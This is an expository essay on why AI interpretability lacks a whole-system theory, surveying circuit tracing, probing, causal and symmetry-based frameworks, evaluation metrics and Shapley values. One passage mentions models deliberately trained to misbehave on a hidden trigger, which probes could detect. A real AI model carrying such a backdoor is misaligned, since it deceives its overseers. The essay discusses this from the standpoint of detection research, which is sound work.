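# The missing theory of whole-system interpretability in AI

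## What an integrated theory of interpretability would have to explain

Interpretability research studies how artificial intelligence models arrive at their outputs. Nearly all of today's leading models are neural networks. Developers write the procedure that trains a network but not the rules it ends up following, so even they have to investigate it afterwards. Explainable AI (XAI) is the broad field of research on methods for explaining to people how a model behaves and why it gives its outputs. Within XAI, mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computations to recover the algorithms it runs.

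The field has many interpretability techniques but no accepted theory of how their results fit together. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found 4 works on interpretable machine learning for 2014 in one research database and 960 for 2024. Researchers can often say something useful about why a model gave a particular answer, but they have no agreed way to combine many such findings into an account of everything the model computes, let alone of a product that contains the model.

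### A model completes a sentence about Dallas

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Its units, called neurons, each take in several numbers, multiply each by a weight, add up the products and pass on a result. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results from earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples to improve the outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers the network computes internally, called activations, change with every input.

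A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, other layers process it at each position, and every layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, as a person would, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. Both processes would produce "Austin", so we cannot tell from the output alone which one the model used.

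To settle it, researchers have to find something among the activations that stands for Texas. They call this a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Looking at single neurons is often not enough, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common hypothesis that networks hold more features than they have dimensions, so features have to overlap. If a layer has a thousand activations, any one state of it is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and "Texas" could be a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

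The claim that networks encode features as directions, or as linear subspaces, of their activations is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form the activations *h*(*x*) on an input *x* are roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

*h*(*x*) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there is good evidence of representations that do not fit it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that applies the hypothesis by learning to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network, with 30 million features, to build a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

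In the stand-in they could trace a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city. Together these pushed the output towards "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which skipped Texas, was also at work.

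### Attribution, probing and intervention

An attribution is a score for how much an input, a training example or an internal component contributed to an output. In the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" and "capital" would presumably score high and "Fact" low. These scores would show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Researchers can also score internal components, as they did to draw the arrows in the Dallas circuit.

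In probing, a researcher instead collects activations from many prompts and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them, such as which state a city is in. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists inferring "the model computes with this" from "a probe can read this" among the common unsupported inferences in the field. For example, a network could carry the information that Dallas is in Texas and still reach "Austin" by the shortcut alone.

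To find out what the model uses, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change an internal value and see how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues set the Dallas features to negative values in the original model. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and swapped those in for the Texas features while the model ran the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model was only reciting a memorised sentence.

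The account is still partial, because the stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly and reuses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. These gaps raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Interventions are good evidence of faithfulness for the parts tested, but much weaker evidence that no other parts matter. Barez and colleagues point out, for example, that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

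### The whole model and the whole system

"Whole system" can mean two things. A whole-model explanation accounts for everything a model computes, on the Dallas sentence and every other input. A system-level explanation accounts for the behaviour of a deployed system, which includes the model, its tools, memory, prompts and any other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other applications.

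Explaining a system's answer takes both an account of the model and a record of what the software around it did. Suppose an assistant looks up the capital of Texas on the web before it answers. The model's Texas features might then do very little, and the reason for "Austin" would lie mostly in the page that the search returned and in the software that pasted it into the prompt. Even a perfect account of the model would leave out what text reached it, and a full log of the search would not show how the model processed the page. Circuit methods leave more unexplained in agents, systems that act over many steps, because most of these methods account for one token at a time.

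### Techniques, taxonomies and frameworks

The LIME technique explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs. The weights of the simple model serve as the explanation.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's taxonomy sorts mechanistic techniques by scope (from a single neuron up to a circuit), by task (such as locating a feature or discovering a circuit) and by whether the researcher only observes the network or also alters it. This helps newcomers navigate the techniques, but it doesn't explain how to resolve disagreements between techniques applied to the same model, or how to combine their results when they agree. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that the tasks researchers now pursue fall short of a holistic understanding of neural networks.

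A framework has to do more. It is a set of definitions and rules that says what is to be explained, what counts as a correct explanation and how explanations combine. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one under the name Bayesian Teaching. It treats explaining as an attempt to shift somebody's beliefs, and it has four components: the fact about the model that a person should come to believe (Θ), the explanation shown to that person (*x*), a model of how the person learns (*P*_L) and a model of how the explainer chooses (*P*_T). The rule for choosing is

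*P*_T(*x* | Θ) ∝ *P*_L(Θ | *x*) · *P*(*x*)

In words, the explainer should be more likely to pick an explanation if it would do more to lead this learner to the right belief, and *P*(*x*) makes demanding or complicated explanations less likely to be picked. In LIME, for example, Θ is the boundary between the model's decisions near one input, *x* is the set of linear weights, and the learner model measures how closely the linear boundary matches the real one. Separating the components let Yang and colleagues argue for testing the first three more or less independently, when each new method would otherwise need its own user study.

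This is a fairly complete account of explanation to people, but it offers less on how to combine explanations. Yang and colleagues suggest assembling single cases into a curriculum that conveys the model's general behaviour, which makes the explanation longer and more complex. But a curriculum does not show how the Dallas circuit relates to the circuit for another question. Five years later, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still found that deep learning lacked a systematic framework for breaking phenomena into components with their own explanations. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic".

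### Why explanations of single behaviours do not add up

Recent experiments on circuits give several reasons to doubt that we could do without a framework by explaining one behaviour at a time, starting with the Dallas sentence, until none remain.

To begin with, it is often unclear which inputs an explanation covers. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, took four standard tasks and wrote variants of each that changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter and left the task itself alone. They extracted a circuit for each variant in three models and checked whether it also worked on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in only 43. In 86 pairs one circuit worked on the other variant but not the reverse, and in 7 neither did. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in,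 then has the model name the object in a given box. A circuit from prompts about the first object on the list scored 0.93 for faithfulness on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. (On this scale a circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than an empty circuit scores 0.)

A method can also make the opposite error and merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit evidently combined two mechanisms, which could not be inferred from its high scores alone.

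Explanations also use different units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, separately from large components (attention heads and whole processing blocks) and from individual neurons. With large components, the circuit for a typical example shared 88.6% of its parts with the common circuit for its task, but disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but the typical overlap between an example's circuit and its task's circuit fell to 3.9%. An explanation in terms of heads and one in terms of neurons can therefore both be sound without there being an obvious way to translate one into the other.

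The choice of test also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani compared two methods of scoring components on the same task and found that the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports something similar for a much-studied behaviour, in which the model reads that one of two named people gave something away and must name the other. Each combination of method and metric found a different, incomplete part of the known circuit, and good average scores could hide failures on individual inputs.

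These results don't rule out a common account. A circuit that transfers in only one direction may contain the other, as Rai and colleagues note, and the models in these experiments were small. But there is no agreed rule for telling containment from coincidence. Part of what is missing is identifiability, meaning that exactly one explanation satisfies a given set of criteria. If two different circuits pass the same test, it is unclear which belongs in the larger account.

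### What depends on a whole account

Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, judge current techniques for explaining a model's outputs to be unreliable. In many cases, nobody can trace how a model got from a prompt to its answer. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads its representations across many neurons, while the techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often require their products to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say this makes it harder to design oversight and testing standards, and to assign liability when a system causes harm.

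Incomplete methods are enough for some jobs. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Simple probes could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active, without any theory of the rest of the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some leading developers already use interpretability to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended, though it is unclear how much the newer techniques improve on simple alternatives.

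The gap seems to matter most when investigators claim that a model lacks something. One good finding may be enough to show that a model has a hidden goal, but to show that it has none, an investigator needs some idea of how much of the model the search has covered. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if they found nothing wrong using their methods, that would be only very modest evidence of safety, because they might well have missed the relevant computation.

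### Five questions for any proposal

Several research traditions have tried to supply the missing framework, but they differ enough that they are hard to compare directly. We can ask the same five questions about each.

1. What does it explain? The answer might be one output, one behaviour, a whole model or a deployed system. Some proposals set out to explain a model to a particular person, and others describe the computation whoever is reading.

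2. When does an explanation count as correct? Candidates include matching the model's outputs, surviving interventions and improving a person's predictions. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a proposal has to say which it means.

3. How do accounts of parts combine into an account of the whole? A proposal needs some rule for two circuits that share components, or for two explanations in different units.

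4. What does it predict in advance? Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before they measured the effects of interfering with them, so the Dallas circuit could have turned out wrong. A theory of the whole model should go further and predict behaviour on kinds of input that nobody has yet examined.

5. Has anyone applied it to a large current model? Rai and colleagues worked with models of between 124 million and about 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but a lightweight one from October 2024, and even there Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

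## Attempts to agree on what an explanation is

Few explainability papers formally answer the first two of these questions, what a proposal explains and when its explanations count as correct, though any paper on explanation would seem to have to answer them. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from the 2023 and 2024 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users.

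The count is rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked it by hand-answering 25 questions chosen at random from the more than 12,000 the model answered, and they agreed with the model on 22 (88%). That is a small sample, and an error rate of around 12% matters a lot for a property that only 11% of papers seem to have. The true share could be several points higher or lower, but only a much larger error would mean that formal definitions are common.

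They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. About 71% had used feature attribution, which scores a model's inputs, but they named 16 different techniques of this kind. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. This is some evidence for the methods, but people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

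Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should have settled what its methods were for and how to test them before developing them. If two methods highlight different parts of the same image and neither has a stated goal, nobody can say which did better, so the results don't accumulate. They want researchers to define an explanation by its purpose, such as debugging or auditing, and test it for that purpose. Their criticism is mainly of methods presented as useful to somebody, and they largely exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding.

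One of the three objections they answer is that many existing methods are broken, so building foundations on them would be a mistake. They reply that foundations could be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that new methods produce useful insights quickly, while theory may take years. They accept this but think good theory would save more effort in the long run.

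The objection from the history of deep learning is harder to answer. Deep learning did very well even though its methods came first and its theory is still catching up. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved and researchers could compare them on shared benchmarks, and that XAI has no such signal. This description seems right, but it doesn't show that definitions have to come first. Researchers could agree to compete on a benchmark while still disagreeing about what the words mean.

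### Ten years of the same complaint

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) objected that many authors claimed their models were interpretable but few said precisely what that meant. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, then specified whom explanations were for. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the aim as AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?" The first is about a single output and the second is about the model's behaviour in general, so a method that helps answer one may not help with the other.

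Four years later, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from 12 sources. Only two defined both words. One source defined explanation in more or less the same way that another defined interpretation, as how well an observer can understand the reasons for a decision. Palacio and colleagues worried about a precedent in research on adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Researchers there had proposed many defences without first defining what counted as an attack, and many of these soon proved ineffective.

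They define an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts, and an interpretation as the meaning assigned to the explanation. The facts are low-level quantities such as a network's weights. Suppose a method colours a photo of a chicken to show which pixels most affected the classification. Producing that heatmap is the explanation, and the statement that the model recognised the chicken by its beak is an interpretation of it. The distinction is useful because the heatmap can be computed correctly while the statement about the beak is wrong.

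Even with this vocabulary, the field remains divided. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) find no agreement on whom XAI is for, what it should achieve or how to measure its success, and they propose moving past it. They point out that DARPA wanted to serve end users, but the methods have mostly helped developers find bugs. They also cite evidence that explanations can fail when they matter. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

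Afroogh and colleagues see a dilemma behind these failures. A deep explanation of a complex model may be faithful but too hard for most users to follow, while a superficial one they can follow misrepresents the model. This looks too strong, because a simplified explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, it is true that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin", even though that statement omits nearly all of the computation. But the dilemma is serious for a whole-model explanation, which can't leave much out.

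Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations for end users with a programme in which expert communities test and certify what systems do. They cite acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Their programme also includes work on the scientific foundations of AI, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical study of model internals. So they would keep mechanistic interpretability, provided nobody presents its results as explanations of the real world.

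### A causal ground truth

Others think the field can still agree on a definition. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that a correct explanation does have a ground truth to match, namely the causal model of the system in question. (Karimi is also one of the many authors of the post-XAI paper.) A structural causal model has four parts:

*M* = ⟨*U*, *V*, *F*, *P*(*U*)⟩

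*V* is the set of variables the model explains, *U* is the set of outside influences it takes as given, *F* contains an equation for each variable in *V* in terms of its causes, and *P*(*U*) is the probability distribution over *U*.

Karimi sorts the questions people ask of XAI into six kinds. The first two are about what explains the distribution of the data and what factors generated it, and answering them requires observations. The next two are about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work, and they require interventions. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and whether the decision would have differed if the input had. These require counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world that produced the data, while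 "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision.

Two theorems follow. The first is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, given standard assumptions such as no unmeasured common causes. The second is that any causal model that differs from the true one, even in a single equation, leads to a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

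These results are less surprising than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the first theorem is nearly immediate. The second relies on the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is most of what the theorem is meant to prove. Karimi denies that this makes the exercise a tautology, and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor in principle, which researchers approximate but rarely have.

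For a neural network, though, the true causal model is known. Its layers and outputs are the variables, its weights determine the equations, and the input supplies the outside influences. The developers of Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore already had a complete causal model in the network itself. They could intervene on it as they liked, but they couldn't understand it. Karimi acknowledges that people can't follow billions of low-level variables, and calls for causal abstraction, which groups them into fewer high-level ones. But Karimi also accepts that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone. The true causal model can be used to test whether changing the Texas features changes the answer, but not whether "Texas" is the right unit for the explanation.

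Questions about the world have the opposite difficulty because the world's causal model is hidden. Researchers may miss a common cause, the amount of data they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal graphs often fit the same observations.

Karimi's standard would rule out correlational scores as full answers to "how" and "why" questions, though feature importances would still be good enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. Palacio and colleagues had been more permissive, arguing that discovering a model is unfair is valuable even if nobody knows the cause. Karimi also discusses an objection from psychology. People reason about objects and forces, and ask what a reasonable person would have done, which is hard to express in equations over a fixed set of variables.

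This is at least an account of systems. A causal model predicts the results of untried interventions, and its parts combine because one equation's output can be another's input. Karimi gives a standard for such a model but does not build one for a large network.

### Symmetries between a model and its user

A definition can also depend on who has to understand the model. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose four conditions, each requiring something to stay the same under a transformation, and hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a given user if it satisfies all four.

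Inference equivariance requires that the user can predict the model's outputs. Write *f* for the model, *f*_h for the user's mental model of it, and τ for a translation into the user's terms. Leaving out the probabilities in the original version, the condition is

τ(*f*(*x*)) = *f*_h(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*

In words, running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Checking this directly means testing every possible input, which is infeasible for all but tiny models. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

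Information invariance makes the check more manageable. It requires a much smaller summary *Z* of the input *X* that keeps everything relevant to the output *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *Z*) = 0

This means that someone who knows *Z* learns nothing more about *Y* from the rest of *X*. For instance, a summary for telling cats from dogs could leave out the brightness of any individual pixel.

Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what the user's words mean. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of symbols paired with the set of objects they apply to, so a translation is sound if it preserves the objects. For example, "black" can be soundly translated into French as "noir" but not as "un".

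Structural invariance requires the model to be of a kind the user can reason about. Take a model that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce it, because no weighted sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ has that pattern. A researcher who also understands thresholds can use

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2·max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

which is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 0 again when both are on. The same model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

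These conditions would disqualify much of the field. Feature attribution fails because it scores the original inputs, with no guarantee that a smaller sufficient summary exists. Even a decision tree, usually considered transparent, fails if it works on individual pixels. Barbiero and colleagues also exclude sparse autoencoders and any concept-based model that uses an unconstrained network to turn concepts into outputs, since that network could have any structure.

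Barbiero and colleagues offer a rule for combining parts. Components that map concepts to other concepts can run in sequence or side by side, and the result is another model of the same type. But the rule is for building new models, and the finished model must still pass all four conditions for a particular user. A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku would presumably fail them, and the definition would then be of little help in explaining it. Barbiero and colleagues report no experiments and call on others to validate the framework formally.

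### A loan refusal in the GFGE schema

The most recent of these proposals doesn't try to say which explanations are right. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, published in October, offers a common way to write down how any method arrives at its explanation. The name stands for General Framework for Generating Explanations. Each operation in a method gets one of five roles:

- data interpretation, which establishes what the inputs mean and which of them could change;
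- model interpretation, which reads a mechanism that the model actually uses;
- output interpretation, which records what the model returned;
- post-hoc analysis, which covers any additional test, search or approximation;
- aggregation, which selects and words the claims for the audience.

If one operation uses evidence from another, an arrow connects them, so the method becomes a graph. Zhong writes the representation of a method *f* as

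Φ(*f*; *q*, *u*, *c*) = (*G*_f, *r*)

where *q* is the question, *u* the audience, *c* the context and *G*_f the graph. The record *r* lists every claim with its source, the operation that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, and its scope, assumptions and limitations.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. With LIME, the graph would run as follows.

1. The question is why the model refused this application, and the audience is the applicant. Software turns the application into numbers, and the model returns a refusal.
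2. In data interpretation, the analyst gives the features readable names, such as "late payments in the past year".
3. Model interpretation is inactive, because LIME doesn't look inside the model.
4. Post-hoc analysis begins when LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the application.
5. In output interpretation, the software records the original refusal and the model's response to each copy.
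6. Post-hoc analysis resumes, and LIME fits a linear model with only a few terms to those responses.
7. Aggregation turns the largest weights into a sentence, perhaps "Late payments counted most against you", and links it to the record.

Post-hoc analysis appears twice because Zhong's rule is to split a method wherever the source of the evidence changes.

Writing the explanation out this way exposes some gaps. The weights describe LIME's linear approximation of the bank's model, which applies only to cases close to this application. If the bank's features were abstract combinations of other variables, step 2 would fail, and the applicant would get accurate scores for features they couldn't interpret. If the applicant asked how to get approved next time, the graph would need evidence about which features a person can change and what else would change with them. LIME doesn't provide this evidence,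 so the analyst would have to mark that part as unresolved.

GFGE therefore rules out claims without a traceable source, such as a language model's fluent but unsupported account of its own reasoning. The person or program that writes the final sentence may not add to the recorded claims either. But a false claim with a complete record still fits the schema, and Zhong states that fitting it does not establish correctness or usefulness. Li and Subramani's two methods disagreed about the circuit for the same task, yet both would have valid graphs. GFGE is a way to order methods, and its arrows connect steps within one explanation but do not connect explanations of different behaviours.

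Its reliability is also unknown. Zhong applied the schema to many familiar types of method, then compared it with two other frameworks on three further cases chosen for their variety. One person did all the coding, so it hasn't been measured whether two people would draw the same graph. Describing an agent that acts over many steps might require repeated passes through the schema or an extension of it.

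### Whether one definition could suit everyone

Some people think the search for a definition is misguided because explanations depend on who wants them and why. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives the example of credit scoring, where a customer might only need to know which factors, such as a late payment, lowered their score. Barbiero and colleagues attribute to Murphy (2023) the stronger view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will.

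Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user. The definition is the same for everybody and takes the user as an input, much as Yang and colleagues' Bayesian Teaching includes a model of the learner. This answers the claim that no general definition could mention users. It is less convincing in practice, because Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of the user's mental models as given. Somebody still has to find out how a loan applicant or a safety inspector reasons, which was a large part of the original difficulty.

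Whether the Dallas features activate the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fact about the network and doesn't vary with the reader. The reader does affect how much detail we should give and which features we should group together. So the dependence of explanations on their readers is a strong argument against a single format for explanations, but a much weaker one against a common standard for whether they are true of the model.

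### Five tests in place of a definition

Researchers may be able to compare explanations without first agreeing on a definition. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues proposed evaluating mechanistic methods on five dimensions. Researchers currently judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how well they recover a behaviour, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change what a model does) by how much the behaviour changes. People use all three to steer models but have no common scale for comparing them.

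| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
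| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers disable them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model |

Causal validity shows how the scoring works. Imagine that a model scores 0.80 on prompts about state capitals. It scores 0.20 when researchers disable a proposed circuit, and 0.60 when they disable everything else. Then

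necessity = 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75

sufficiency = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75

Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If disabling the circuit lowers the score by 0.60 on capitals and by 0.30 on each of two unrelated tasks, specificity is 0.60/1.20, or 0.5. Li and Subramani's circuits of large components, which were barely specific to their tasks, would presumably score low on this measure.

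Barez and colleagues want researchers to fix the model and the behaviour in advance, include baselines such as random directions and single neurons, vary the seeds and settings, and report all five results along with the failures. A strong method should do well on every dimension, so an unfaithful explanation could not pass just by being readable. Reporting every result would also make the dilemma that Afroogh and colleagues describe measurable, by showing how much faithfulness a method loses for each gain in human understanding. Shared scores might also provide the signal of progress that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing. Some benchmarks already exist for parts of this, including MIB, which scores circuits on standard tasks.

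The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Barez and colleagues list themselves. Other measures might be just as good, the thresholds for success have little theoretical basis, human studies are slow, and running all five evaluations on a large model could be prohibitively expensive. Barez and colleagues also give no rule for choosing between a stable but incomplete explanation and a more complete one that changes with the random seed.

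Completeness here also has a narrow meaning, because it applies to an explanation of one behaviour, which the researcher defines by choosing a set of prompts. One of Rai and colleagues' circuits for the box task could look nearly complete or quite poor, depending on that choice. Even if each of a thousand circuits scored highly, we would still not know how they interact when the model uses several at once.

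## Shapley values, a theory that unified methods for scoring inputs

Feature attribution, a common kind of explanation that scores a model's inputs, does have a theorem about which answer is correct. The "features" here are the inputs, not internal features like the ones in the Dallas circuit. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six methods shared one form, and proved that only one way of setting the scores in that form meets three reasonable conditions.

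### Splitting a score between two inputs

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a simpler model in its own right. It has a switch *z* for each of the *M* inputs, which is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent, and it adds up the scores of the inputs that are present:

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φ_M *z*_M

Here φ₀ is the output with no inputs present, and φᵢ is the score of input *i*. LIME has this form, as do DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through a neural network. Three methods based on game theory also have this form: Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence.

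The three conditions are:

- local accuracy: φ₀ and the scores add up to the model's actual output;
- missingness: an absent input scores zero;
- consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall.

The only scores that satisfy all three are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. Then

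φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out input *i*. In words, add the inputs one at a time in a random order, record how much the output changes when input *i* arrives, and average over all the orders.

Imagine two models that a bank might use to give applicants points.

| Inputs present | Model A | Model B |
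|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income | 10 | 20 |
| Long credit history | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

In model A, income adds 10 points if it arrives first and 30 if it arrives second, when it raises the total from 20 to 50. Its score is the average, 20. Credit history adds 20 if it arrives first and 40 if it arrives second, so its score is 30. The scores add up to 50, as local accuracy requires.

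We can also get these numbers by following Shapley's own proof of uniqueness. We rewrite model A as 10 points for income, 20 for history and a bonus of 20 for having both. Each input gets its own points, plus half the bonus, because the bonus depends on both inputs in the same way.

Model B has no bonus. It gives 20 points for income and 30 for history, so its scores are also 20 and 30. The theorem guarantees one set of scores for each model, but many models can share the same scores. Suppose an applicant has a long credit history and is looking for a steady job. The job would add 30 points under model A and 20 under model B, but the applicant can't tell from the scores which model the bank uses. The additive explanation is also wrong about model A on partial applications. It predicts 20 points for income alone, when model A gives 10.

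Lundberg and Lee used the theorem to criticise and fix existing methods. LIME weights its altered copies of an input by a rule of thumb, so its scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. But exact scores require the output for every combination of inputs (more than a million for 20 inputs), so Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of combinations.

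### Removing inputs and approximating models

To use the formula, somebody has to decide what it means for an input to be absent, because most models can't process an application with the income left blank. Lundberg and Lee defined *v*(*S*) as the model's average output given the inputs that are present. To make this easier to compute, they suggested assuming that the inputs are independent.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, made this decision one of three that define a method: how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each input's influence. Occlusion, for instance, sets an input to zero, examines one prediction and records the change. A permutation test shuffles an input across a whole dataset and records how much the model's error grows. SHAP averages over possible values of the missing inputs, examines one prediction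 and summarises with Shapley values. The framework covered 26 existing methods, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new ones by combining the choices differently. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the work, calls the framework "perhaps the broadest unifying theory yet".

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the missing inputs, conditional on the ones that are present, is the only way of removing inputs that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But this method can give a nonzero score to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income, but people with steady incomes tend to have long credit histories. Knowing someone's credit history then changes the output we expect, so credit history gets a nonzero score. Averaging without the condition avoids this, but it feeds the model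 combinations of inputs that may never occur.

Two years later, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, unified eight methods in a different way. In their account, each method looks for the simple model *g* that best approximates the real model *f* around one input *x*₀:

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from *Z*

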